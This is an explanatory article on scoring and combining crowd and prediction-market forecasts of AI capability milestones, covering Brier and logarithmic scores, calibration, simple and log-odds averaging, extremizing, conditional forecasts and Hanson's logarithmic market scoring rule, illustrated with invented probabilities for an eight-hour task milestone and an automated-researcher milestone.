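# Combining crowd and market forecasts of AI milestones: simple averages, markets and linked questions

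## How forecasts are scored, pooled and linked

An AI milestone is a stated capability or result, such as finishing a day's programming work without help, with a date and a rule for deciding whether an AI system has reached it. People who plan around AI want to know how likely such milestones are. No formula gives the answer, so they ask other people, usually many, and combine their forecasts.

The simplest way to combine forecasts is a simple average, the unweighted mean of everyone's probabilities. An organiser can instead run a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if the milestone is reached, and treat the price as a probability. The organiser can also link questions, so that news about one milestone changes the forecast for another. Researchers disagree about which method gives the best forecasts for the effort, and most of their arguments were first made about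 weather, elections and wars rather than AI.

### Scoring a probability

A probability forecast assigns a probability to each possible outcome of an event, and the probabilities add up to one. A yes-or-no event needs only one number, since 70% for yes implies 30% for no. A single outcome can't show that a 70% forecast was wrong, because events with a 70% chance fail to happen three times in ten. To judge a forecaster, you need a rule that turns each probability and outcome into a score, and many questions to average over.

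The best-known scoring rule comes from the US Weather Bureau. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) worried about forecasters who tried to improve their scores by forecasting something they did not expect. He proposed squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Brier added the squared differences for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score. Some later studies do the same, so published Brier scores may be on different scales.

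The squaring is what keeps forecasters honest. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is q and states p. The score to expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The forecaster cannot change the first term. The second is zero only when p equals q, so the forecaster does best by stating what they believe. This no longer holds if the gap between forecast and outcome is not squared. A forecaster who believes 70% would then expect an average gap of 0.42 from stating 70% but 0.30 from claiming certainty, so exaggerating would improve the expected score. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, call a rule strictly proper if stating one's true belief, and nothing else, gives the best expected score.

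The logarithmic score is strictly proper too. It is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. With natural logarithms, a 70% forecast scores 0.36 if the event happens and 1.20 if it doesn't. The two rules differ most when a forecaster is nearly certain and wrong. If an event happens after one forecaster gave it 10% and another 1%, their Brier scores are close, at 0.81 and 0.98, but their logarithmic scores are 2.30 and 4.61. A forecast of 0% would score infinity.

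Waghmare and Ziegel point out that two proper scoring rules can rank the same pair of imperfect forecasters in opposite orders, even with unlimited data. They report that the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, while Metaculus, another such site, uses the logarithmic score. Records on the two sites therefore aren't directly comparable. Some statisticians, including Gneiting and Raftery (2005) in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, also flip the sign so that higher scores are better.

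Questions about AI can stay open for years, and people change their minds in the meantime. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, describe how a four-year tournament funded by the US intelligence community scored forecasts that changed over time. Its organisers scored each day's current forecast, averaged the daily scores for each question, and then averaged across questions, so a question that stayed open for a year counted no more than one that closed within a week.

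### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time, events given 20% happen about 20% of the time, and so on. A good forecaster needs more than calibration, as Brier's own example shows.

Brier took ten real forecasts of rain, and it rained on three of the ten occasions. A forecaster who couldn't tell one occasion from another would do best to say 30% every time, which scores 0.42 on Brier's doubled scale, or 0.21 on the single one. Those forecasts would be perfectly calibrated, because it rained on 30% of the occasions given 30%, but useless to anyone deciding which day to stay indoors. The real forecasts scored 0.19 on the doubled scale, less than half as much, because the forecaster mostly gave high probabilities to the occasions when it rained and low ones to the others.

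Merkle and Hartman call that second ability discrimination, and they set out a standard way to split the average Brier score into parts:

Brier score = uncertainty + miscalibration − discrimination.

Uncertainty is the score of someone who always states the base rate, which is the share of questions that turn out "yes". It depends only on the questions, so it is the same for every forecaster who answers them. In an invented set of 100 questions, 30 turn out "yes". A forecaster who says 30% each time has no miscalibration and no discrimination, and scores 0.21. A second forecaster says 60% on 40 of the questions, of which 24 turn out "yes", and 10% on the other 60, of which 6 do. This forecaster also has no miscalibration but scores 0.15, and the difference of 0.06 is entirely due to discrimination.

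Because of this split, if two forecasters have the same average score on the same questions, the better calibrated one must discriminate worse. Knowing that a crowd is "well calibrated" on AI is of little use without also knowing how it compares with the base rate. Merkle and Hartman warn that the base rate loses much of its meaning across mixed topics, because it depends on which answer to each question is listed first. In a set of AI questions, the share of "yes" answers depends partly on how bold the question writers were.

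### Polls and markets

In a prediction poll, each participant states a probability, can revise it while the question is open, and gets a score once the outcome is known. The organiser pools the individual forecasts using the simple average, the median (the middle forecast), or a more elaborate method. Experts have long pooled their judgments this way; an article in Scientific American mentions decades of use in weather forecasting.

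Participants in a prediction market buy and sell a contract that pays, say, one dollar if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so they don't have to state a probability. If the contract costs 40 cents, a trader who thinks the event has a 60% chance expects to gain 20 cents on each one, so she buys, and her buying pushes the price up. Trading slows when nobody sees a profit worth the money at risk, and observers take the last price as the crowd's probability. Trading pools the participants' views, and those who stake more move the price more. Each buyer needs a seller, either another participant or a market maker, which is a program that always offers to buy and sell at prices set by a formula.

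Markets and polls also differ in what participants compete on. In the tournament behind *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, market participants competed on earnings, while poll participants, working alone or in teams, competed on Brier scores.

### What goes into a milestone question

Neither method works on a vague question. A question about an AI milestone needs a measure, a threshold on that measure, a date, and a source of resolution, which is the publication, person or body used to settle the answer.

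*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon, a widely used measure. Researchers time skilled people on software tasks, run AI agents on the same tasks, and fit a curve that relates the human time for a task to the agent's chance of success. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. METR, the organisation where this work began, publishes current values for the 50% and 80% horizons on its web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

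An 80% horizon of eight hours means that an AI agent succeeds about 80% of the time on tasks that take a person eight hours, though the agent may need far less time. The 80% is an average across such tasks, so the agent's chance on any one of them can be higher or lower. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks near that length, GPT-5 always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

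The example used throughout is event H, in which an AI system completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2027. The measure is the 80% time horizon, the threshold is eight hours, and the source can be METR's page. This question is fairly precise, but it still has a gap because METR does not measure every model. In mid-2026, its list of recent models without a published horizon included GPT-5.5. A system could therefore pass the threshold in December 2027 without an entry on the page to prove it.

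Real questions come close to H. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) when an AI model would reach 80% success on software tasks of eight hours or more. The Metaculus question *When will an 8 hour, 80% reliability time horizon be achieved* uses the same measure and threshold but covers only Anthropic models on the scale of Claude Opus 4. An Anthropic model of another size, or any competitor's model, could make H true and leave the Metaculus question open.

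Some milestones can't be measured directly. The same Forecasting Research Institute survey included a question on artificial general intelligence, defined as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The question resolves positively if more than half of the panel agrees that such a system exists, so panelists are forecasting both the technology and their colleagues' opinion of it.

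The second event in the running example, R, is of this harder sort. R occurs if a laboratory demonstrates an automated AI researcher by the end of 2028. This is not yet a usable question because people could argue for months about what counts as a demonstration, so we assume that a named panel of judges will decide.

### Three kinds of link

Questions can bear on one another in three ways.

One event may imply another. If an AI system reaches the threshold in H by the end of 2027, it has also done so by the end of 2028, so the probability for the later date can't be lower. A forecast of a date is a series of such yes-or-no forecasts, one for each possible deadline. Waghmare and Ziegel describe a score for these forecasts, the continuous ranked probability score, which amounts to the Brier score added up over all the deadlines.

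Events can also be combined with "and" or "or". *Mathematical Foundations for Social Computing* (2020) has examples from American elections: the same candidate wins both Ohio and Florida, or the Republican wins at least one of Ohio, Pennsylvania and Virginia. The probabilities of the individual events limit the probability of a combination but usually don't determine it.

The third link is the conditional forecast, the probability of one event on the assumption that another does or doesn't happen. This is the link between H and R. An AI system that can handle a day's programming task seems a likely step on the way to an automated researcher, though neither event guarantees the other. Here are some probabilities for them, all invented:

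- P(H) = 0.4
- P(R given H) = 0.5
- P(R given not H) = 0.1

The probability of R follows by weighting the two conditional forecasts:

P(R) = 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.26.

Now suppose that a strong new model comes out and P(H) rises to 0.8. With the conditional forecasts unchanged, P(R) becomes 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42. The full set of outcomes, before and after the news, looks like this:

| Outcome (invented probabilities) | Before | After |
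|---|---|---|
| H and R | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| H without R | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| R without H | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Neither | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| R in total | 0.26 | 0.42 |

The table contains information that the separate forecasts don't. Someone who knew only that P(H) = 0.4 and P(R) = 0.26, and assumed the events were independent, would put the chance of both at about 0.10, half the true figure of 0.20. The link also works from R to H. Before the news, learning that R will happen would raise the probability of H from 0.4 to 0.20 ÷ 0.26, or about 0.77.

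All of this depends on the conditional forecasts not changing, and some news would change them. If a company turned out to have trained its model narrowly on tasks like METR's, P(H) would rise but P(R given H) should fall, and P(R) might hardly change.

If H and R were polled separately, the news would affect the forecast for R only if forecasters updated it themselves. The average on H would rise as people revised their answers, while the average on R would stay at 0.26 until the people forecasting R came back to it. If half of them moved to 0.42 and half never returned, the average would be 0.34. Leaving the forecast at 0.26 when 0.42 is right adds (0.42 − 0.26)², or about 0.026, to the expected Brier score. Nothing in the polls would reveal the error, because P(H) = 0.8 and P(R) = 0.26 together break no rule of probability. They conflict only with conditional forecasts, which separate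 polls don't require anyone to state.

The three positions disagree on how much to do about this. Advocates of averaging would keep the questions separate and correct the average lightly. For instance, they might give more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, or they might extremize, which means moving the pooled probability away from 50% because averaging tends to leave it too close to 50%. They rely on forecasters to notice that H matters for R, and giving recent forecasts more weight helps those who notice count for more.

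Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, proposed building the links into the market. A combinatorial market keeps one joint probability distribution over many questions and accepts bets on combinations and conditions as well as on single events. With a suitable pricing formula, the trade that raised H to 0.8 would immediately move R to 0.42. Such a market is hard to scale because M yes-or-no events have 2^M joint outcomes, which is four for the two events in the table above but more than a billion for 30 events. *ParlayMarket* (2026) aims to work around this problem.

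Questions can also be linked without trading. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues asked eight skilled forecasters how their view of a distant outcome would change if a given nearer event did or did not happen. A poll on H and R could collect the two conditional forecasts in the same way, and a computer could do the arithmetic. Each forecaster would then have to give three numbers instead of the one needed for a plain poll on R, and somebody would have to decide which links are worth asking about, because 20 questions make 190 pairs.

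## The case for averaging forecasts

An organiser who polls people on event H, the eight-hour milestone, has to combine their probabilities into one. The organiser can take a simple average without knowing who has been right before or how the forecasters' opinions depend on one another. The result is never less accurate than the typical forecast in the poll.

### Why disagreement lowers the crowd's error

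Suppose n people give probabilities p₁ to pₙ, with mean m, and the outcome x is 1 or 0. Each person's error has two parts, the distance from the crowd's mean and the mean's own error:

pᵢ − x = (pᵢ − m) + (m − x).

Now square both sides and average over the forecasters. The cross term disappears because deviations from a mean add up to zero. Rearranging what remains gives

(m − x)² = average of (pᵢ − x)² − average of (pᵢ − m)².

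The crowd's Brier score equals the average individual Brier score minus the variance of the forecasts, which measures how much the forecasters disagree.

Suppose three people give H probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, and H happens. Their scores are 0.16, 0.09 and 0.01, which average 0.0867. The mean forecast is 0.733 and the variance of the forecasts is 0.0156, so the crowd scores 0.0867 − 0.0156 = 0.0711. If H had not happened, everyone would have scored much worse, but the crowd would still have beaten the average individual score by 0.0156.

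The crowd therefore never does worse than its members do on average, and it does better whenever any two of them disagree. Its best member can still beat it, as the person who said 0.9 did here, but the organiser could only have benefited by knowing in advance whom to trust.

A new forecaster helps most by being about as accurate as the others while making different mistakes. Disagreement alone is not a reason to add someone. If a fourth person gives H a probability of 0.1, the variance rises from 0.0156 to 0.0869, but the average individual score rises by more, from 0.0867 to 0.2675, so the crowd's score worsens from 0.0711 to 0.1806.

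*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) examined which kinds of error averaging removes. It used forecasts from the US intelligence community's tournament, which had questions such as whether Serbia would become a candidate for European Union membership within four months. Its model splits inaccuracy into bias (a systematic lean in one direction), noise (reactions to irrelevant signals) and missing information. Simple averaging worked almost entirely by reducing noise. This is a limitation because, if three people each know a different relevant fact, averaging treats their disagreement as noise and dilutes all three facts.

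### Why equal weights are hard to beat

A plain mean of forecasts often does better than a combination with estimated "optimal" weights, a finding that economists call the forecast combination puzzle. Giving better forecasters more weight would help if anyone knew the right weights, but in practice someone has to estimate them from past questions.

In *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, Smith and Wallis (2009) attributed the puzzle to error in estimating weights from a limited sample. They supported this with simulations and a re-examination of an earlier economic study. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2016) worked out the algebra in *The forecast combination puzzle*. A small invented example shows how little room there is for error.

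If two unbiased forecasts of a quantity have uncorrelated errors with variances of 1 and 1.5, the best weight on the more accurate forecast is 0.6, which gives a combined error variance of 0.6. Equal weights give 0.625, only 0.025 more. If the organiser has to estimate the weight, and the estimation error is unrelated to the current forecasts, the combined variance increases by the variance of the estimated weight times the variance of the difference between the forecasts, which is 2.5 here. An estimated weight that averages 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1 therefore adds 0.025, which makes the combination no more accurate than one with equal weights.

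If the errors are normally distributed, it takes roughly two dozen past questions to estimate this one weight that precisely. A panel of 50 people has 49 weights to estimate, and a track record builds slowly when AI questions stay open for years. Claeskens and colleagues also show that if the weights and the forecasts come from the same data, the combination can be biased even when every individual forecast is unbiased.

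For organisers who insist on unequal weights, Smith and Wallis recommend basing them on each forecaster's past squared error and ignoring the correlations between forecasters, because estimating the correlations usually loses more accuracy than it gains. They also found that in one well-known economic example the simple average's advantage was too small to matter in practice. Even so, equal weights require no estimation, so other weights are worth using only if they are shown to be more accurate.

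Chen, Chu and colleagues (2005) found a similar result for American football in *Information Markets vs. Opinion Pools*. They pooled probability forecasts from 1,966 entrants in an online contest covering 210 games. Weighting entrants by their accumulated scores did not make the pool more accurate than weighting them equally. Football should suit such weights, since results come in every week. Even Sun, Hanson and colleagues (2012), who design combinatorial markets, write in *Probability and Asset Updating using Bayesian Networks for Combinatorial Prediction Markets* that weighted forecasts are best in theory but that a simple unweighted average has been surprisingly difficult to beat.

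### What averaging does to calibration

The most serious objection to the simple average is that it loses calibration. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved in *Combining probability forecasts* that a weighted average of calibrated forecasts is never itself calibrated if it gives weight to at least two different forecasts. The average also lacks sharpness, meaning it stays too close to the base rate.

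To see why, imagine 100 questions, half of which turn out "yes". Two forecasters work from independent evidence, and each says either 80% or 20% on every question.

| Forecasts (invented) | Questions | Average forecast | Turned out "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say 80% | 34 | 80% | 32 (94%) |
| One says 80%, the other 20% | 32 | 50% | 16 (50%) |
| Both say 20% | 34 | 20% | 2 (6%) |

Both forecasters are calibrated. Each says 80% on 50 questions, and 40 of those turn out "yes", made up of 32 of the 34 where the two agree and 8 of the 16 where they don't. When both say 80%, each has evidence that the other lacks, and their combined evidence justifies 94%, but the average of their forecasts is still 80%.

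The plain average of two calibrated forecasts, p₁ and p₂, is underconfident unless the forecasters always agree. A calibrated forecast's covariance with the outcome equals its own variance, so the average's covariance with the outcome is the mean of the two forecasts' variances. The average's own variance is smaller than that by a quarter of the variance of p₁ − p₂, because disagreements partly cancel out. The average is therefore underconfident in the sense that, on the best straight-line fit, the outcome frequency changes by more than ten percentage points for every ten-point change in the average.

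So disagreement between forecasters lowers the crowd's squared error but also worsens its calibration. Averaging can still be worthwhile despite the theorem. In the table's example, each forecaster has a Brier score of 0.160, the average scores 0.131, and the best possible use of the two forecasts scores 0.118. The plain average therefore achieves about two-thirds of the available improvement.

Forecasts of dates have the same problem. If one person expects a milestone around 2028 and another around 2034, each give or take a year, averaging their distributions produces a forecast far wider than either. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) gives a theoretical example with three equally good forecasters. The averaged distribution has an expected variance of 4.16, but the squared error of its mean is 2.83. Averaging the forecasters' percentiles instead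 of their probabilities gives a variance of 3.5, which is lower but still too high.

One remedy, described in *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025), is to average the probabilities that the event will have happened by each date and then adjust the result with a curve. The curve has two parameters and leaves the average unchanged when both equal 1. Fitting those parameters and the weight on each source requires data from past events, so the shortage of resolved questions is a problem here too.

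Leaving the average as it is can also make sense. People are often overconfident, and averaging pulls their forecasts back towards the middle. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, cites work by Hora showing that an average of overconfident forecasts can be better calibrated than the individual forecasts. Individual overconfidence can partly cancel the underconfidence that averaging introduces, so an organiser who corrects only for the underconfidence could make the forecast worse.

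### Correcting the average lightly

Most defenders of averaging accept the theorem and respond with a few small adjustments. The simplest is to average the forecasts' log-odds instead of their probabilities. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Unlike probabilities, which range from 0 to 1, log-odds have no upper or lower limit.

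A simple average of forecasts is distorted because probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, give the example of a best available forecast of 0.9 that people miss at random. They can overshoot by at most 0.1 but undershoot by as much as 0.9, so their mean tends to fall below 0.9. An alternative is to average the log-odds. For forecasts of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, these are 0.405, 0.847 and 2.197. Their mean is 1.150, or a probability of 0.760, slightly above the simple average of 0.733.

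Another adjustment gives more weight to recent forecasts and to people who know the subject. Baron and colleagues multiplied a forecast's weight by 0.6 for each day since the forecaster made it. They also asked people to rate their own expertise on each question, and found that weighting forecasts by these ratings, and giving the lowest levels no weight, improved the average Brier score. Such weights avoid some of the problem behind the combination puzzle because the organiser chooses one simple rule instead of fitting a separate weight for each person.

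Recency weights would help with R, the automated-researcher milestone, where half the forecasters had moved to 0.42 and the other half had stayed at 0.26. If the unrevised forecasts are a week older than the new ones, multiplying each forecast's weight by 0.6 per day of age gives them less than 3% of the new forecasts' weight and raises the average from 0.34 to 0.416. That decay suits questions like those in the tournament, which were open for 56 days on average. It would work less well on a question that stays open for three years, because it would give almost no weight to forecasts more than a week old, including those from people who had checked the news and seen no reason to change their minds.

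The third adjustment, extremizing, multiplies the pooled log-odds by a factor greater than 1. With a factor of 1.5, the pooled log-odds of 1.150 become 1.725, and the forecast goes from 0.760 to 0.849. Baron and colleagues write the same operation in probabilities, with a as the factor:

new p = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ).

They also give a reason for extremizing that doesn't depend on the limits of the probability scale. A careful forecaster who knows she's missing information will say 60% when her own evidence points to something higher. That may be right for her. But if the others are equally cautious and each is missing something different, the group has more information than any member thinks she has. The median needs correcting for this as well as the mean.

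Baron and colleagues tested the idea on 80 yes-or-no questions from the tournament's first year. They split the forecasters on each question by self-rated expertise and found the factor that gave the best Brier score.

| Forecasters and pooling method | Best factor | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| More expert, mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| More expert, median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
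| Less expert, mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Less expert, median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

The experts' forecasts needed less extremizing, as you'd expect if the experts felt they were missing less information. In both groups, the median beat the mean before this correction, but the mean beat the median afterward. These gains are somewhat overstated because the extremizing factors were chosen using the same questions that produced the scores. With one factor and 80 questions, the overstatement is probably small, and other studies also support adjusting forecasts. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) built a log-odds method with one adjustable parameter that beat several common pooling methods on forecasts by more than 1,300 people about 69 geopolitical events. In *Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration*, Turner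 and colleagues (2014) adjusted each person's forecasts before averaging them in log-odds, and improved on the simple average's Brier score by 26.7%.

Choosing the factor is the hard part. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, an online post, lists the added free parameter as a drawback of extremizing and reports a range of 1.16 to 3.92 for the best factor in the data on 69 events. Applied to a pooled forecast of 0.760, the bottom of that range gives 0.79 and the top gives 0.99, which a planner would treat very differently.

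### One extreme forecast

An organiser might instead worry about a single strange answer. Say four people give H probabilities of 0.6, 0.7, 0.75 and 0.9, and a fifth thinks H is very unlikely. The trimmed mean below drops the highest and lowest forecasts and averages the other three.

| Fifth forecast | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median | Log-odds average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.610 | 0.683 | 0.700 | 0.615 |
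| 0.01 | 0.592 | 0.683 | 0.700 | 0.498 |
| 0.001 | 0.590 | 0.683 | 0.700 | 0.384 |

The fifth person's forecast lowers the mean by about the same amount whether it is 0.1 or 0.001, and the median and trimmed mean are the same in both cases. The log-odds average is more than 20 percentage points lower with 0.001, and a forecast of exactly 0 would make it 0. Researchers who use log-odds or similar scales therefore adjust such forecasts before combining them. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues changed 0 to 0.01 and 1 to 0.99, and Chen and colleagues did the same for their logarithmic pool. The table suggests that even a forecast of 0.01 has a large effect on the log-odds average in a group of five.

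The best method depends on why the fifth person disagrees. If they misread the question or typed 1 instead of 100, the median is a good choice because it ignores their forecast. But if they are the only one who remembered that METR doesn't measure every model, the log-odds average comes closest to reflecting what they know. Another drawback of the median, as Baron and colleagues point out, is that in a small group it depends heavily on who happened to take part.

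Trimming can also help when nobody has made a mistake. An average becomes more underconfident as the crowd grows more diverse, so *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* (2014) proposes removing the outlying forecasts before averaging the rest. In a large panel, this narrows a pooled forecast of dates without the need to choose an extremizing factor.

### When extremizing makes a forecast worse

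Extremizing is justified when forecasters have different evidence. If they all read the same papers and benchmark results, their agreement is much weaker evidence that they are right. In the example with 100 questions, doubling the log-odds corrects the average exactly, turning 80% into 94%. But if the two forecasters shared all their evidence, so that they always agreed and were right 80% of the time, the same correction would worsen their Brier score from 0.160 to 0.180.

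Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, worked out how much extremizing different mixtures of private and shared evidence can justify. In a version of their simplest model, two people forecast whether an AI agent will succeed at its next task. They start at 50% and update their estimate to (successes + 1)/(attempts + 2). Each sees two attempts succeed and forecasts 75%. Their combined evidence justifies 5/6, or 83%, if they watched four different attempts between them, but only 75% if they watched the same two.

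When forecasters share evidence, their average may even need to move towards the starting point. Suppose the two people saw one of the same attempts, and the first says 75% while the second says 50%. The first saw two successes, so the shared attempt succeeded and the second person's other attempt failed. Together they saw two successes in three attempts, which justifies 60%, but their average is 62.5% because it counts the shared success twice. Lichtendahl and colleagues tested a related method on loan defaults and defective used cars and found it more accurate than existing methods, though they combined forecasts from statistical and machine-learning models, not people.

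They also argue that extremizing should move a forecast away from the base rate, not from 50%. In Phoenix, where it rains on about 10% of days, a 40% forecast of rain is bolder than a 30% one. Suppose an ambitious AI milestone has a base rate of 10% and the pooled forecast is 30%. Extremizing away from 50% by a factor of 1.5 lowers the forecast to 22%, while extremizing away from the base rate by the same factor raises it to 46%. The choice therefore determines whether the crowd's evidence is treated as making the milestone more or less likely. With few comparable milestones to count, the organiser may not know the base rate well enough to choose.

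Baron and colleagues state that their correction depends on errors being equally likely to fall on either side of the best available forecast. A shared belief about the pace of AI can violate this assumption. Suppose everyone who forecasts H extends the same trend in time horizons, but progress is about to slow and a well-informed person would give H a probability of only 0.4. The simple average of 0.733 adds (0.733 − 0.4)², or 0.111, to the expected Brier score. The log-odds average of 0.760 adds 0.129, and the extremized forecast of 0.849 adds 0.201. The variance of the three individual forecasts is 0.0156 whether the shared belief is right or wrong, so the organiser can't detect the mistake from how much the forecasters disagree.

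## The case for combinatorial markets

An average covers only one question, however an organiser adjusts it. Suppose a researcher has no special insight into whether AI systems will reach the eight-hour milestone, H, but has good reason to think that if they do, an automated AI researcher, R, would soon follow. She can't report that link in separate polls on H and R. She can raise her forecast for R, but that number combines her knowledge of the link with a guess about H, and readers can't separate the two.

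In a combinatorial market, a trader can bet on how likely one event is if another happens, without betting on whether that other event will happen. Sun and colleagues quote an argument by Chen and Pennock that such markets are worth having because they collect more information, by letting traders express how events are related as well as how likely each one is.

### Where ordinary markets and scored forecasts fall short

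Hanson built his case on the weaknesses of two older methods. An ordinary market needs at least two people who want to trade the same contract at about the same time. Combinations of events vastly outnumber traders, so most contracts would attract no offers. Anyone who leaves an offer open also risks that news will arrive and someone else will accept it before they can withdraw it. The problem is worst when everyone knows that one person is better informed than they are. The researcher who understands the link between H and R would find nobody to bet against, so prices would never reflect her knowledge.

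Hanson also doubted that careful traders should bet with one another. One trader's gain is another's loss, so an offer to bet suggests that the other side knows something. People trade more in real markets than this reasoning allows, perhaps because they are irrational or like to show off their expertise, but he thought it might be hard to get much more of this trading for new markets.

A proper scoring rule avoids both problems because it works with a single forecaster. It is harder to pool forecasts when several people state probabilities for many linked events. Suppose two forecasters both think H and R are unrelated, but one gives each event a probability of 0.8 and the other gives each 0.2. Averaging their joint distributions gives H a probability of 0.5 and both events together a probability of (0.64 + 0.04)/2 = 0.34, which makes R 68% likely if H happens. The average contains a strong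 link that neither forecaster believes in. That link reflects uncertainty about which forecaster is right rather than anything about AI research, though an organiser who shares that uncertainty might defend it.

Other pooling methods also have problems. Hanson cites a result that any method that meets two of three reasonable-sounding requirements copies one forecaster's distribution. The first requirement is that events every forecaster considers independent stay independent in the pool. The second is that new evidence has the same effect whether it arrives before or after pooling. The third is that dropping a question before pooling gives the same forecasts for the remaining questions as dropping it afterwards.

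### The logarithmic market scoring rule

Hanson's solution was to let forecasters share one scoring rule by taking turns. The market shows a current probability for every joint outcome. Anyone can replace those probabilities with their own, and they receive the score of their new forecast minus the score of the one it replaced. This is an ordinary scoring rule when there is one participant, but it works as a market maker when there are many, because each change amounts to a bet. A trader gains if she raised the probability of the outcome that occurs and loses if she lowered it.

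The usual version is the logarithmic market scoring rule. If a trader moves the probability of an outcome from p to x, her assets in that outcome change by

b ln(x/p),

where b is a constant that the organiser chooses. Suppose b is 100 and two traders in turn raise the probability of H, first from 0.4 to 0.6 and then to 0.8.

| Trade on H | If H happens | If H doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| First trader, 0.4 to 0.6 | +40.5 | −40.5 |
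| Second trader, 0.6 to 0.8 | +28.8 | −69.3 |
| Market maker | −69.3 | +109.9 |

The market maker would have gained or lost the same amounts whether one person had made the whole move or fifty people had pushed the price up and down along the way, because everything between the starting and final probabilities cancels out. Each trader does best by moving the price to the probability she believes, for the same reason that an honest forecast is best under the plain logarithmic score. The sponsor's money also addresses Hanson's worry about careful traders, because someone who improves the forecast can expect a profit even if nobody else is making a mistake.

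The sponsor can cap its loss. If the market starts with N equally likely outcomes, the sponsor can lose at most b ln N, which happens when traders end up certain of the true outcome. With b = 100, the maximum loss is 138.6 for the four joint outcomes of H and R, and 2,079 for 30 yes-or-no questions. The maximum grows in proportion to the number of questions, even though each added question doubles the number of outcomes. Sun and colleagues suggest choosing the largest acceptable loss and dividing it by ln N to get b.

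Unequal starting probabilities change the market maker's maximum loss. If the market opened with the invented probabilities used so far, R without H would start at 0.06, and the market maker could lose 281 if that outcome came true. A smaller b reduces the maximum loss but makes prices easier to move. A trader who moves H from 0.4 to 0.8 risks 109.9 when b = 100 but only 11 when b = 10, so a single misinformed trader could shift the price while risking little.

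Linking the questions costs the sponsor nothing extra, apart from computing. Hanson shows that if the sponsor opens the market at probabilities she believes, her expected loss is at most b times the entropy of that distribution, a measure of how much is left to find out. For H and R together, this limit is 114.5. With two separate market makers, opening at 0.4 and 0.26, the limits add up to 124.6. The total is higher because learning about H partly answers R, and with separate market makers the sponsor pays for that information twice.

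Taking turns also helps with the underconfidence of averages. In the earlier example, two forecasters with independent evidence each said 80%, though their combined evidence justified 94%. In a market, the first would move the price from 50% to 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. The second could multiply those odds by the 4 to 1 that her own evidence supports, moving the price to 16 to 1, or 94%. To do this, she has to know how far her evidence overlaps with what is already in the price. An organiser needs the same knowledge to choose an extremizing factor, but the forecaster has money at stake if she gets it wrong.

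### Betting on the link alone

Suppose the researcher thinks R has a 60% chance if H happens, while the market gives it 50%. She raises P(R given H) from 0.5 to 0.6, again with b = 100.

| Outcome (invented probabilities) | Before | After | Her gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| H and R | 0.20 | 0.24 | +18.2 |
| H without R | 0.20 | 0.16 | −22.3 |
| R without H | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Neither | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0 |

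She gains 100 ln(0.6/0.5) if both events happen and loses 100 ln(0.5/0.4) if H happens without R. If H doesn't happen, she neither gains nor loses. P(H) stays at 0.40, and P(R) rises from 0.26 to 0.30.

She could have brought P(R) to 0.30 with a plain bet on R, which would gain 14.3 if R happened and lose 5.6 if it didn't. But she would most likely lose because H failed, which she never claimed to know anything about. The bet would also raise P(H) from 0.40 to 0.42, because R is evidence for H in this market, even though nobody had learned anything about H.

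Hanson uses the term "modularity" for the property that prevents this. A trade on P(R given H) changes neither P(H) nor P(R given not H). If the market has a third question, its probability stays the same within each of the cases "H and R", "H without R" and "not H". Laskey, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Graphical Model Market Maker for Combinatorial Prediction Markets*, note that the logarithmic rule is the only market scoring rule that leaves the condition's probability unchanged in this way. Under any other rule, a specialist's bet on the link between H and R could disturb the forecasts of people who specialise in H.

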